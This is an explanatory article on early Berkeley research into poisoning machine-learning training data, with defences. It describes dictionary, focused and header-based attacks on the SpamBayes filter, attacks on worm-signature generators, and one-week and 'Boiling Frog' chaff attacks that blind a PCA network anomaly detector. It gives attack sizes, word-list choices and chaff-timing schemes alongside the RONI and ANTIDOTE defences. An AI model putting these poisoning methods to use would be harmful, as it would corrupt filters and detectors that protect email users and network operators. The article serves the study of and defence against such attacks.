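# Benjamin Rubinstein's early poisoning attacks on spam filters and network anomaly detectors

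## Training-data attacks before 2008 and the Berkeley group

Data poisoning means tampering with the data a machine-learning system trains on, so that it learns something wrong. Spam filters and network intrusion detectors are easy targets because they train on email and network traffic, which outsiders can send. In 2008 and 2009, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, carried out two such attacks and tested defences against them, working with Intel's Berkeley laboratory on the second study. In the first, they made SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, block its users' legitimate mail. In the second, they caused a detector of abnormal network traffic to miss a later attack, and they proposed a more resistant detector called ANTIDOTE.

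Benjamin Rubinstein, then a doctoral student, was one of the nine authors of the SpamBayes paper and the first author of the ANTIDOTE paper. His thesis, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, reports the effects of both attacks. When an attacker controlled 1 percent of the training messages, the spam filter misclassified 40 percent of legitimate mail as spam. Extra traffic equal to 10 percent of normal volume made the network detector miss seven times as many attacks as before.

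### Retraining as a way in

Older intrusion detectors used rules that experts wrote by hand. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) explains the turn to learning by noting that such rules often miss new kinds of intrusion. A learned detector derives its rules from examples of normal and hostile activity. Most learning methods assume stationarity, meaning that the data a system processes in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Email violates this assumption because spammers change their pitches and users change what they write about, so a filter trained only once becomes less accurate over time.

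The usual remedy is to retrain the filter. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes an organisation that retrains SpamBayes every week or so on the mail all its users have received. Anyone who can email the organisation can therefore put messages in the next training set. Careful labelling by hand does not prevent the attack, because the attacker's messages really are spam and the attack relies on their being labelled as spam.

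Barreno and colleagues had identified the general problem two years earlier. A system that learns continuously is designed to change its predictions over time, so an adversary can try to steer those changes, and gradual steering may be hard to notice.

Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the filter alone and disguises the message. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives the familiar example of a spammer who writes "V1@gra" for "Viagra". Readers still understand the word, but the filter has no score for it. However, every distortion makes the advertisement harder to read and so less profitable.

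Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) illustrate poisoning in *The security of machine learning* with a spammer who plans to send the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign, he sends the victim an innocent-looking message that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages contain the same words, so a filter that only records which words occur will score them alike. If the filter trains on the second message as legitimate mail, the spammer can later send the pitch without disguising it. The filter must retrain before the campaign starts, and the attack would be much harder with a pitch full of words like "Viagra".

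### The classification of attacks

In a 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems along three axes. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which look for weaknesses in the trained system. Poisoning is causative and evasion is exploratory. The second, security violation, separates integrity attacks, which get hostile input accepted (false negatives), from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes useless. The third, specificity, runs from targeted attacks on one particular input to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of inputs.

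In 2006, the group's definition of availability covered both false negatives and false positives. By the time of the SpamBayes paper, the group had narrowed it to false positives, meaning legitimate input that is rejected, and the later papers use this narrower definition. The email examples below follow the 2010 version of the scheme.

| | Integrity: bad input gets in | Availability: good input stays out |
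|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Innocent-looking mail trains the filter to pass a coming spam | Spam stuffed with ordinary words trains the filter to block ordinary mail |
| **Exploratory** | The spammer misspells or replaces telltale words | The spammer forges the victim's address as sender, and bounces and angry replies bury the victim's inbox |

Each of the four cells has a targeted and an indiscriminate form, which makes eight classes.

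In their SpamBayes study, Nelson and colleagues focus on causative availability attacks. They test both ends of the specificity axis, with a broad attack on all of a victim's legitimate mail and a narrow one that a company might use to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a customer. They assume that the victim always trains on attack messages as spam. This assumption favours availability attacks, because mail with that label mostly teaches a filter to block more. An availability attack can also help spam get through, since a spammer may wreck a filter so that its owner switches it off and has to look at the spam again.

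The attack on the traffic detector is the causative integrity case. An attacker who plans to flood a network along one route first sends chaff, extra traffic meant only to mislead the detector, along that route. The detector trains on the chaff and learns to treat large swings in traffic there as normal, so the later flood raises no alarm. In his thesis, Nelson pairs the two studies as one case study of availability and one of integrity.

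### How much data an attacker needs

The 2006 paper gives a single worked example to show how hard such an attack is, since the classification does not measure difficulty. The example came out of an earlier project of Nelson's. He and several colleagues had built a detector for email viruses that learned what a user's normal outgoing mail looked like. It classified about 99 percent of messages correctly for most of the viruses they tried. Nelson writes that the team never considered that the training data might contain malicious messages, and that this oversight led to his first project on learning against an adversary.

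The example replaces the virus detector with one simple enough to analyse exactly. Each observation is a point in space. The detector accepts any point within a fixed radius of the average of its training points and raises an alarm for any point outside that ball. At each retraining, it adds the newly accepted points to its training set and recentres the ball on the new average. The attacker wants it to accept a point far outside the ball. His best strategy is to place points just inside the edge, on the line towards the target, wait for the ball to shift, and repeat.

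The attacker's early points help him at first but hinder him later, because they stay in the training set and make the average harder to move. If the detector starts with *N* honest points, the attacker needs at least *N*(e^*D* − 1) points to move the centre by *D* radii. With 1,000 honest points and a shift of three radii, he needs about 19,000. The number of points required grows exponentially with distance, even if the attacker has full knowledge of the detector and controls all new data.

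Nelson points out that this protection comes from the detector never forgetting old data, which also makes it adapt less and less to legitimate changes in traffic. Barreno and colleagues describe a more general trade-off in which relying on prior knowledge makes a learner less flexible, while relying on incoming data makes it easier to manipulate. Their proposed defences try to balance the two. These include penalising complicated rules to leave an attacker less to exploit, slightly randomising the position of the decision boundary, and checking each newly trained detector against a reserved set of known intrusions. Barreno and colleagues called this part of the paper speculative and left it to later research to find out whether any of the defences worked.

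### Theory before the Berkeley work

The earliest theory of learning against an adversary that the Berkeley group knew of was Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, published in journal form in 1993. It extends a model by Leslie Valiant, who defined what it means to learn a rule from random examples drawn from any distribution in 1984 and allowed errors in the examples in 1985. Each example is drawn at random and correctly labeled with probability 1 − β. With probability β, it is chosen by an adversary who has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule and the learner's internal state.

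Kearns and Li proved that a learner can keep its error below ε only if the rate of bad data, β, is smaller than ε/(1 + ε). For 90 percent accuracy, at most about 9 percent of the data can be bad. The limit holds for any algorithm, regardless of how long it runs or how much data it uses, and for nearly any class of rules worth learning.

The proof uses two candidate rules that agree on most examples but disagree on two, *u* and *w*. The first rule labels *u* positive and *w* negative, and the second does the reverse. Whichever rule is true, the disputed example it labels positive makes up a share ε of the honest positive examples. The adversary uses every error to plant the other disputed example among the positives. The learner then receives the genuine one at a rate of (1 − β)ε and the fake at a rate of β. When these rates are equal, at β = ε/(1 + ε), the positive examples look the same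 under either rule. The same method works on the negative examples, so the learner can only guess which rule is true.

Random mistakes are far less harmful. If the only errors are randomly flipped labels, some classes of rules can still be learned when nearly half the labels are wrong. Learning theorists still study the malicious model. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) examines it forty years after Valiant.

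At 1 percent contamination, Kearns and Li's theorem rules out any guarantee of an error below roughly 1 percent. They also show that, for finite classes of rules, a learner with unlimited time can reduce its error to about four times the contamination rate. SpamBayes does far worse, losing 40 percent of legitimate mail at the same contamination. The comparison is loose, because the theory assumes that some rule in the class is exactly right, which nobody can guarantee for email. Still, it suggests that most of the damage came from the way SpamBayes learns and that a better learner could avoid much of it. The theorem could not have predicted this, because it concerns the best possible learner rather than a particular program.

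### Attacks on worm-signature generators

Practical attacks appeared in 2006 in the neighbouring field of worm signature generation. A worm is a program that spreads by itself between vulnerable computers. Signature generators collect suspected worm traffic, identify strings of bytes that mark it, and pass those strings to a filter that blocks any traffic containing them. Much of their training data therefore comes from the worm's author.

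In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song attacked Polygraph, a worm signature generator. An earlier attack on Polygraph slipped harmless traffic into the pool of worm samples, which more reliable labelling would prevent. Newsome and colleagues showed that Polygraph could be attacked even when the labels were correct. One of its methods builds a signature from every feature that all the worm samples share. In their "dropped red herring" attack, the worm's author puts 400 meaningless strings into every early copy of the worm, and all 400 end up in the signature. He then leaves one string out of new copies. The signature misses them all until Polygraph catches one and issues an update, and then he leaves out the next string.

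They checked their formulas for a related, randomised attack by running the learner on variants of a real web server exploit. They also modelled the spread of a worm among a million vulnerable machines. A worm that only varied its contents as much as possible infected 4,990 machines before the defence stopped it. With the red herrings, it infected 330,000, even though they assumed that each new signature reached every machine instantly.

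Polygraph also had a Bayesian method, which adds up evidence from separate features much as a spam filter does. It resisted the red herrings but was vulnerable to another attack, in which each copy of the worm carries some features from a set that appears in full in a small share of legitimate traffic. Legitimate requests containing the whole set then score as more worm-like than the worm itself, so at any threshold the system either blocks those requests or misses every worm. Newsome and colleagues noted that Bayesian spam filters were open to the same kind of attack, an observation close to the Berkeley group's work two years later. They suggested remedies only as possible directions, such as learning algorithms that withstand malicious samples or a deeper analysis of what each feature does.

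Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, targeted availability. Barreno and colleagues summarise their attack on Autograph, a signature generator, in two steps. A machine under the attacker's control first scans the network so that Autograph classes it as infected. It then sends packets that imitate legitimate requests to a chosen resource, and Autograph derives a rule that blocks the real requests too. The obvious fix is to test every new signature against a stock of normal traffic before using it. Chung and Mok (2007) argued that this fails when normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and devised two further attacks that such a check cannot stop.

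A 2004 report from Dalhousie University had already dealt with poisoning spam filters. The worm studies concerned a kind of system that Newsome and colleagues themselves said nobody had yet deployed widely. SpamBayes, by contrast, had more than 700,000 downloads when Nelson and colleagues attacked it, and they tested two defences in the same paper.

### Who did the work

The Berkeley project began before Rubinstein joined it. Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson, Russell Sears, Anthony Joseph and J. D. Tygar wrote the 2006 classification. Barreno and Nelson were doctoral students, and Professors Joseph and Tygar supervised them. According to Siebel Scholars' *Benjamin Rubinstein*, a profile from his student years, Rubinstein had a different adviser, Peter Bartlett, and worked with Joseph's group and Intel Research Berkeley. He finished his doctorate in 2010.

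Rubinstein is listed fifth of nine on the SpamBayes paper. His position does not indicate how much he contributed, because the names after Nelson and Barreno are alphabetical: Chi, Joseph, Rubinstein, Saini, Sutton, Tygar, Xia. The ANTIDOTE paper lists Rubinstein first, then Nelson, then Ling Huang, who worked at Intel's Berkeley laboratory, followed by the rest of the team.

In his 2008 thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno calls Nelson an "instrumental partner" in developing the concepts and results. He thanks Sears for helping to define the early stages of the research and Rubinstein for helping to advance the later ones. Nelson credits Barreno and Rubinstein with "critical contributions" to his dissertation projects. Barreno, Nelson and Rubinstein all used the SpamBayes study in their theses, and Nelson and Rubinstein also used the network study. Barreno's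 chapter on SpamBayes covers only the attacks, while Nelson's also covers a defence, which may hint at who worked on what. No acknowledgement links a particular attack or defence to a particular person.

The collaboration continued after the doctorates were finished. Huang, Joseph and colleagues restated the classification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper that grew out of a 2010 talk. Rubinstein, by then at Microsoft Research, was a co-author. A textbook followed some years later.

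## The 2008 attack on the SpamBayes spam filter

SpamBayes sorts email into ham (legitimate mail), spam and "unsure". It learns from messages labeled ham or spam, using only which tokens occur in each message and ignoring their order and repetition. Most tokens are words, but pieces of web addresses and header lines count too. Gary Robinson proposed the scoring method in 2003, building on a 2002 essay by Paul Graham. BogoFilter, the Thunderbird mail client and the learning component of SpamAssassin use the same method, so an attack on one may work on the others.

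### How SpamBayes scores a message

Training gives each token a raw score between 0 and 1, which compares how common the token is in spam and in ham:

raw score = share of spam containing it / (share of spam containing it + share of ham containing it)

A token that occurs only in ham scores 0, and one that occurs only in spam scores 1. A single sighting is weak evidence, so SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare tokens towards 0.5. With the default settings, a token that occurs in *n* training messages gets

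*f* = (0.5 + *n* × raw score) / (1 + *n*)

A word that has appeared once, in a spam message, therefore scores 0.75 and not 1.

To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent significance tests. For *m* tokens it computes

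*A* = 1 − *F*(−2 Σ ln *f*)

*B* = 1 − *F*(−2 Σ ln(1 − *f*))

message score = (1 + *A* − *B*) / 2

where *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2*m* degrees of freedom. When most tokens point to spam, *A* is close to 1 and *B* close to 0, so the message score is close to 1. By default, a score up to 0.15 means ham, a score above 0.9 means spam, and anything between is unsure. Nelson and colleagues regard ham in the unsure category as almost as bad as ham in the spam folder, because a user who has to search through unsure mail saves little time.

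### What the attacker can do

The attack assumes that the attacker can send email that the victim will later use to train the filter, always labeled as spam. Nelson and colleagues call this the contamination assumption. The attacker controls the body of each message but not its headers. Some victims retrain only on messages the filter misclassified, but an attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong. Nelson and colleagues did not consider users who inspect the training data and delete suspicious messages. They expected attackers to adapt to such checks and chose not to pursue that arms race.

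In the dictionary attack, each email contains an entire word list. Suppose the victim trains on 5,000 ham messages, 5,000 spam messages and 101 dictionary emails, which make up 1 percent of the training set. The effect on a word depends on how often the word occurs in ham.

| | Rare word | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| Ham messages containing it | 5 | 500 |
| Spam messages containing it, before | 0 | 10 |
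| Spam messages containing it, after | 101 | 111 |
| Raw score before | 0 | 0.02 |
| Raw score after | 0.95 | 0.18 |

The attack puts every word on the list into about 2 percent of the spam. A word that had never occurred in spam now counts as evidence of spam if fewer than about 2 percent of legitimate messages contain it, and most dictionary words are at least that rare. The score of a legitimate message with ten rare and ten common scored words rises from practically 0 to about 0.83, which SpamBayes labels "unsure". With twelve rare words and eight common ones, the score is about 0.95 and the message goes to the spam folder.

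The focused attack targets a single message. For example, to block a rival's bid, the attacker sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its employees. Ed Felten had described a simple version in 2004 on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, in a post shared by Boing Boing (2004). He suggested that someone could have poisoned the word "Fahrenheit" just before the release of Michael Moore's film, even for a single chosen user. He also noted that the attack would work poorly on words already frequent in the user's legitimate mail, as the table shows.

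### Why more words never hurt the attacker

Nelson and colleagues treat both attacks as solutions to the same problem. The attacker has some idea of which words the victim's next legitimate message will contain and wants to maximize that message's expected spam score. SpamBayes makes this easy because, for a fixed number of attack emails, adding a word to them does not change any other word's score, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message containing it. Adding a word to the attack emails therefore never hurts the attacker.

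An attacker who knows nothing about the coming message should include every possible token in the attack email. That wouldn't fit in a real email, but a dictionary of the victim's language approximates it. If he knows the exact message, he needs only its words, so the attack email can be short. Most attackers would have partial knowledge and might add the jargon of the victim's trade to a list of common words.

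Nelson later qualified the argument in his thesis. Because SpamBayes ignores tokens with scores near 0.5, a rising score can push a token into or out of the calculation, which sometimes lowers the message score. Including a word in an attack email can also lower that word's own score. With one attack email, this requires a training set in which spam outnumbers ham by at least seven to one, and each additional attack email raises the required ratio. None of his experiments met this condition. Finding the best set of words would be a very hard combinatorial problem, so he used the simpler rule.

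### Results of the attacks

Nelson and colleagues ran their tests on the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 92,189 emails based on mail from the energy company Enron. For the dictionary attack, they used inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and two word lists. The lists were the 98,568-word dictionary of the Aspell spelling checker and the 90,000 most frequent words in a sample of posts to Usenet, an internet discussion system. When the attacker controlled 1 percent of the training messages, the Usenet list made SpamBayes misclassify 36 percent of legitimate email. It did more damage than the Aspell list because it included slang and common misspellings.

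Nelson's thesis gives 37 percent for the same list and 18 percent for Aspell. A simulated attack with every possible token reached 96 percent. Nelson also tried an attack with just the 25,000 most frequent Usenet words and got 19 percent, slightly more than with Aspell, which has four times as many words.

The 1 percent figure counts messages, and the attack messages were very large. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that when attack emails made up 2 percent of the training set, the Usenet emails contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the clean mail together, and the Aspell emails contained 7 times as many. They reply that the number of messages is more visible, but a 90,000-word email is also easy to notice. The result shows how few emails an attacker needs if nobody checks their size.

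The focused attack does not have this weakness. Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and added 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. The attack emails equaled 6 percent of the original inbox, though the paper gives the figure as 16 percent. When the attacker had a 30 percent chance of guessing each word of a target, the filter changed its classification of 60 percent of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32 percent of the time.

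Nelson repeated the experiment for his thesis with larger inboxes, used only targets of more than 100 tokens, and let the attacker know a fixed share of each target's tokens. The attack was much more successful this time. When the attacker knew half the tokens and controlled 1 percent of the training set, the filter classified over 90 percent of targets as spam or unsure. The difference suggests that success depends heavily on the target and on how the experimenter models the attacker's knowledge.

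In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz tried the same idea on BogoFilter without citing the Berkeley paper. They targeted Helios, an online voting system that emails voters their voting credentials. They mixed words from the Helios email templates with typical spam words in messages of 115 words, the average length of a real Helios email. In some cases, fewer than 50 such messages pushed genuine election mail over BogoFilter's 99 percent spam threshold, even after the filter had been trained on the full Enron corpus. They assumed that the victim would mark every attack message as spam. They did not repeat the test on Gmail, because its users share a filter and the experiment might have blocked real election mail.

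### Getting spam through

A year after the original paper, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2009) added a third attack in *Misleading learners*, which gets spam into the inbox. Unlike the earlier attacks, it does not assume that the victim trains on the attacker's messages as spam. The attacker sends "pseudospam", which has the headers of the attacker's usual spam but an innocent body, perhaps copied from a newspaper or a book. Seeing no advertisement, the user may leave it among the legitimate mail. SpamBayes then learns to associate those headers with legitimate mail and lets through later spam that carries them.

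According to Nelson's thesis, SpamBayes normally failed to label about 10 percent of the target spam as spam. Once pseudospam made up 1 percent of the training set, the filter failed on more than 80 percent. Other spam was largely unaffected because it had different headers. Nelson considered the scenario less convincing than the other two because it depends on users mislabeling the pseudospam. Even if they labeled it correctly, the share of ordinary spam that SpamBayes missed rose to nearly 15 percent.

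### Two defences

The first defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter learns from it. In each of five trials, it draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the user's existing mail. It trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compares their errors on the test messages. It rejects the new message if adding it causes a large average increase in errors. One dictionary email has a strong effect on a filter trained on so few messages.

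In the first experiment, Nelson and colleagues compared seven kinds of dictionary email with 120 ordinary spam messages. Every dictionary email reduced the number of ham messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of the 50 test messages, while no ordinary spam reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cutoff between these numbers would have caught every dictionary email and no ordinary spam. The experiment was small, and the gap might narrow with a wider range of ordinary mail, but the group also caught every dictionary email in later, larger tests.

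RONI failed against focused attacks because it measures an email's effect on how the filter classifies mail the user has already received, while a focused attack aims to make the filter misclassify a message that has yet to arrive. The attack email looks harmless unless the old mail resembles the target.

The second defence leaves the attack messages in the training set and moves the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of ham and spam alike, so ham may still score lower than spam even when both score high. Nelson and colleagues trained a filter on half of the data and scored the other half. They then looked for thresholds that separated the two kinds of mail. For any threshold *t*, they counted the spam below it and the ham above it and calculated

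*g*(*t*) = spam below *t* / (spam below *t* + ham above *t*)

They set the lower threshold where *g* was 0.05 and the upper one where it was 0.95, or used *g* values of 0.10 and 0.90 for a narrower unsure range.

After this change, no ham went to the spam folder and only a moderate amount became unsure, but almost all spam became unsure too, even when the attacker controlled only 1 percent of the inbox. The user would have to sort the spam by hand, which is what a spammer who attacks the filter wants. Udam Saini, one of the nine authors, studied both defences in his master's thesis. The group continued to work on RONI, while Nelson's thesis mentions the thresholds only briefly.

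### What practitioners thought

Spam-filter developers already knew about poisoning. In a 2004 Dalhousie University report, *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd had proposed adding common English words to spam so that filters would learn to treat those words as signs of spam. They drew words at random from a list of the 1,000 most common, adding 100 to the body of every spam message in a public collection and two to the subject line. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 85 to 67 percent. In a version of the filter that discarded uninformative words, it fell from 94 to 84 percent. In the worse case, that works out to roughly one legitimate message in ten being blocked, up from one in 28.

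Stern and colleagues did not consider this an immediate danger. They thought all the most active spammers would have to take part, and each would have a reason to cheat, because spam without the added words would be more likely to get through. A filter with a long history of clean mail would also change slowly. As a remedy, they suggested giving less weight to any word that a stranger could easily guess the user uses.

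Graham-Cumming (2006), who developed another statistical filter, POPFile, reviewed the published attacks in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* and similarly concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable". An attack he had devised himself needed 341,700 extra emails to get 101 spam messages delivered.

Nelson and colleagues did not cite the Dalhousie report. In April 2008, Mason (2008) told the SpamBayes mailing list that their attack was very similar to the one in the report and that he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. The attacks are similar, but the Berkeley version removes the main practical obstacle, which was the need for spammers to agree to take part. One sender can carry it out with about a hundred emails.

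Mason also wondered how big the messages had to be and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each one. A limit of 5,000 would affect fewer than 1 percent of the ham messages in the test corpus, but it would force the attacker to split the 90,000-word list into 18 parts. Getting each word into 101 messages would then take about 1,800 emails, or 15 percent of the training set. With the 25,000-word list, it would take about 500, or 5 percent. Nelson replied in his thesis that an attacker can get around a size limit by splitting the dictionary or choosing better words, and that real mail may be longer than the mail in the corpus, which had lost many of its attachments. He is right that a limit does not stop the dictionary attack, though the attacker would need several times as many emails. A limit does nothing against the focused attack, whose messages can be of ordinary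 length.

Mason thought RONI might be worth implementing against the less targeted attack. Van Gasse (2008), a user, wrote the only reply in the thread that discussed RONI. He believed he already did something similar by instinct when he trained his filter by hand.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Nelson's thesis contains some evidence against Mason's remark that spammers were not using the attack. It reproduces four emails sent to his colleagues between 2006 and 2010. Three consist largely of unusual words, such as "commodious delouse corpsman", and the fourth repeats a smaller set of common ones. Spammers often padded their advertisements with random words to get past filters, but none of these emails advertises anything, so that motive cannot explain them. Nelson took the emails as strong evidence of possible attacks. However, they could also be failed mailings or tests of whether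 an address worked, and he had not seen enough such messages to poison a large provider's filter.

There is better evidence of attackers corrupting the labels. In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues analysed four months of user votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers had taken over accounts and used them to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which kept their sending addresses in use for longer. The researchers' detection method identified 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised.

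Google faced the same tactic. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked on fighting abuse there, reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. He counts at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but does not say how well any of them worked. Like pseudospam, these attacks aim to get spam delivered, and they rely on false labels, which the 2008 paper had ruled out. Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data. He also recommends comparing each new filter with its predecessor and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a fixed, curated set of attacks and normal mail.

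## Poisoning a network traffic detector and the ANTIDOTE defence

The operator of a backbone network, which carries traffic between cities, wants to detect unusual traffic. One example is a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a victim with traffic. The flood would show up clearly in its flow, meaning all the traffic that enters the network at one point and leaves it at another, but measuring every flow takes a lot of resources. Routers already report the total traffic on each link. However, a link carries many flows at once, so a surge in one can go unnoticed in the total.

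In *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (2004), Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed a detector that needs only the total traffic on each link. The Berkeley group targeted this detector in their integrity attack.

### How the detector works

At regular intervals, the detector receives one number per link, and together these numbers form a point in a space with one dimension per link. Traffic on different links rises and falls together over the day and the week, so the points lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds this subspace by picking the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. In two networks with more than 40 links each, Lakhina and colleagues found that three or four directions captured most of the variance. They used the first four to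 define the normal subspace.

Let **y** be a new measurement with the average traffic subtracted, and let *P* be the matrix whose columns are the four directions. The detector computes

residual = (*I* − *PP*ᵀ)**y**

and raises an alarm if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold called the Q-statistic. The formula for the threshold assumes that normal traffic follows a Gaussian distribution. The operator chooses what share of normal measurements may exceed it, such as 0.1 percent. In one week of traffic from Sprint's European network, the detector caught all nine large anomalies and raised one false alarm in 999 normal measurements. On Abilene, a research network linking American universities, it caught five of six and raised ten false alarms in 1,002.

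The detector only reacts to the part of an attack that lies outside the normal subspace. If the attack traffic is at angle φ to the subspace, the squared residual it causes is sin²φ times its squared size, or 97 percent of it at 80 degrees and 25 percent at 30 degrees. Lakhina and colleagues also derived the size above which the detector is guaranteed to catch an anomaly. This size is proportional to 1/sin φ, so it nearly doubles when the angle falls from 80 to 30 degrees.

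They noted that in natural traffic, the normal subspace tends to align with the flows with the largest variance, which makes anomalies in those flows harder to detect. An attacker can produce the same effect on purpose.

### Rotating the subspace

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes an attacker who controls a router or some customers' machines at one entry point to the network. In the week before the flood, while the detector is collecting training data, he sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the flow he plans to attack. He cannot delay or delete other people's traffic, and he cannot falsify the routers' reports.

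The effect follows from the way PCA chooses directions. Let **a** be a list with a 1 for each link the flow uses and a 0 for every other link, and let *c* be the amount of chaff in a given time slot. After poisoning, the variance of the traffic along a direction **v** is

var(**v**·**y**) + (**v**·**a**)² var(*c*) + 2(**v**·**a**) cov(**v**·**y**, *c*)

The first term is the variance before the attack. The second is largest for directions close to the flow, so PCA turns the normal subspace towards that flow. A constant stream of chaff would have no effect, because the detector subtracts the average. Because of the third term, chaff is more effective when the attacker sends it at times of heavy traffic.

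Rubinstein and colleagues compared attackers with different amounts of information:

- **Uninformed.** In each time slot, he chooses at random whether to send a fixed amount of chaff or none.
- **Locally informed.** He sees the current traffic on the link where he enters the network. He sends nothing when it is below average. When it is above average, he raises the excess to a chosen power and sends that much. The group called this scheme Add-More-If-Bigger.
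- **Globally informed.** He knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. No real attacker could do this, but the case indicates how far the method can go.

The globally informed attacker's best plan was too hard to calculate exactly, so Rubinstein and colleagues simplified the problem by assuming equal variance in every direction of the normal subspace, which they acknowledged is not true in practice. In the simplified solution, the attacker adds all his chaff to the flow he means to attack, rather than poisoning a very large flow that dominates the components and then attacking along a smaller one. The locally informed attacker can therefore already add chaff to the right flow, and only lacks information about how much to send and when.

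### Results of a one-week attack

The experiments used traffic recorded on Abilene in 2004. The network had 12 entry and exit points and therefore 144 flows, counting traffic that enters and leaves at the same point. The recordings divide each week into 2,016 five-minute slots. The group trained the detector on one week in August and tested it on the next. They chose these weeks because the detector missed the fewest attacks in them.

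They poisoned one flow, trained the detector, and simulated a flood along that flow in every slot of the test week. Repeating this for all flows gave about 290,000 simulated floods for each setting. The attacker's success rate is the share of these floods that the detector missed, which is the detector's false negative rate.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67 percent of the floods. With 10 percent extra traffic, it missed 28 percent when the attacker was locally informed and 38 percent when he was globally informed. The uninformed attacker did worst. With 30 percent extra traffic, the globally informed attacker succeeded about 90 percent of the time, but Rubinstein and colleagues thought that much extra traffic would probably be noticed.

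A year earlier, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* that adding 10 percent extra traffic with Add-More-If-Bigger raised the false negative rate from 4 to 24 percent. This is lower than the 28 percent in the later, fuller study, but both results support the same conclusion.

The 10 percent is a share of the total traffic on the links that the poisoned flow uses. A flow on Abilene crosses 4.5 links on average, so an average link carries about 12 flows. Ten percent of a link's traffic is therefore slightly more than one average flow, and the attacker may have to double the traffic on his chosen route. An operator who measured each flow could notice this, but the detector is meant for operators who find such measurement too expensive.

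Changing the alarm threshold does not solve the problem. A lower threshold catches more floods but raises more false alarms, and poisoning worsens this trade-off at every setting. With 20 percent chaff, the detector performed on average little better than random guessing. Rubinstein and colleagues also found that adding more components to the normal subspace did not protect it.

Some flows were vulnerable even before poisoning. According to Nelson's thesis, the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles lay so close to the normal subspace that an attacker could hide a large flood in them. Poisoning lets the attacker choose which route to flood instead of being limited to those that are already vulnerable.

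### The Boiling Frog attack

The group assumed that the operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's data, after removing any time slots in which the detector raised an alarm. The operator may therefore discard a sudden large amount of chaff before it can affect the retrained detector.

The Boiling Frog attack avoids this by starting with a little chaff and adding more each week. It is named after the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats up slowly. Each week's chaff shifts the normal subspace slightly, and the shifted detector accepts more chaff the following week. The attack resembles the one on the group's simple ball-shaped detector, except that the traffic detector discards old data, so the attacker's early points do not make later shifts harder.

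When traffic on the poisoned links grew by 5 percent a week, the false negative rate reached 50 percent in three weeks. With 15 percent weekly growth, the rate passed 70 percent in the same time. The detector discarded only about 5 percent of the chaff when weekly growth was 5 percent or less. At 15 percent, it discarded much more at first, but after a month it was too badly poisoned to do so.

A one-week attack needs about 18 percent extra traffic to reach the same 50 percent. The group's short paper *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) says the slow attack needs much less chaff but takes moderately longer. However, three weekly increases of 5 percent compound to about 16 percent, so the final level may not be much lower. The clearer advantage is that no week looks very different from the one before.

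### How ANTIDOTE resists chaff

PCA is easy to poison because variance is very sensitive to extreme values. For example, the numbers 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a standard deviation of 1.6, but replacing 14 with 100 raises it to 39.6.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is a more robust measure of spread. It is the median of the numbers' distances from their own median. Statisticians multiply it by about 1.48 so that it matches the standard deviation for Gaussian data. In the example, the median is 12 and the median distance is 1, so the scaled MAD is 1.48. It stays the same when 14 becomes 100. An attacker has to control half of the data to push the MAD to any value he likes.

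ANTIDOTE finds the directions with the largest MAD instead of the largest variance. It also centres the data on the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points, which is more robust than the average that PCA uses.

No efficient method finds the best directions exactly, so ANTIDOTE uses PCA-GRID, an approximate search that Croux and colleagues published in 2007. PCA-GRID starts with a candidate direction and tilts it towards or away from each link's axis in turn, trying a grid of angles and keeping the one with the largest MAD. It then repeats this with a narrower range of angles. After choosing a direction, it removes that direction from the data and searches for the next. Of the robust methods that Rubinstein and colleagues tried, PCA-GRID withstood their attacks best.

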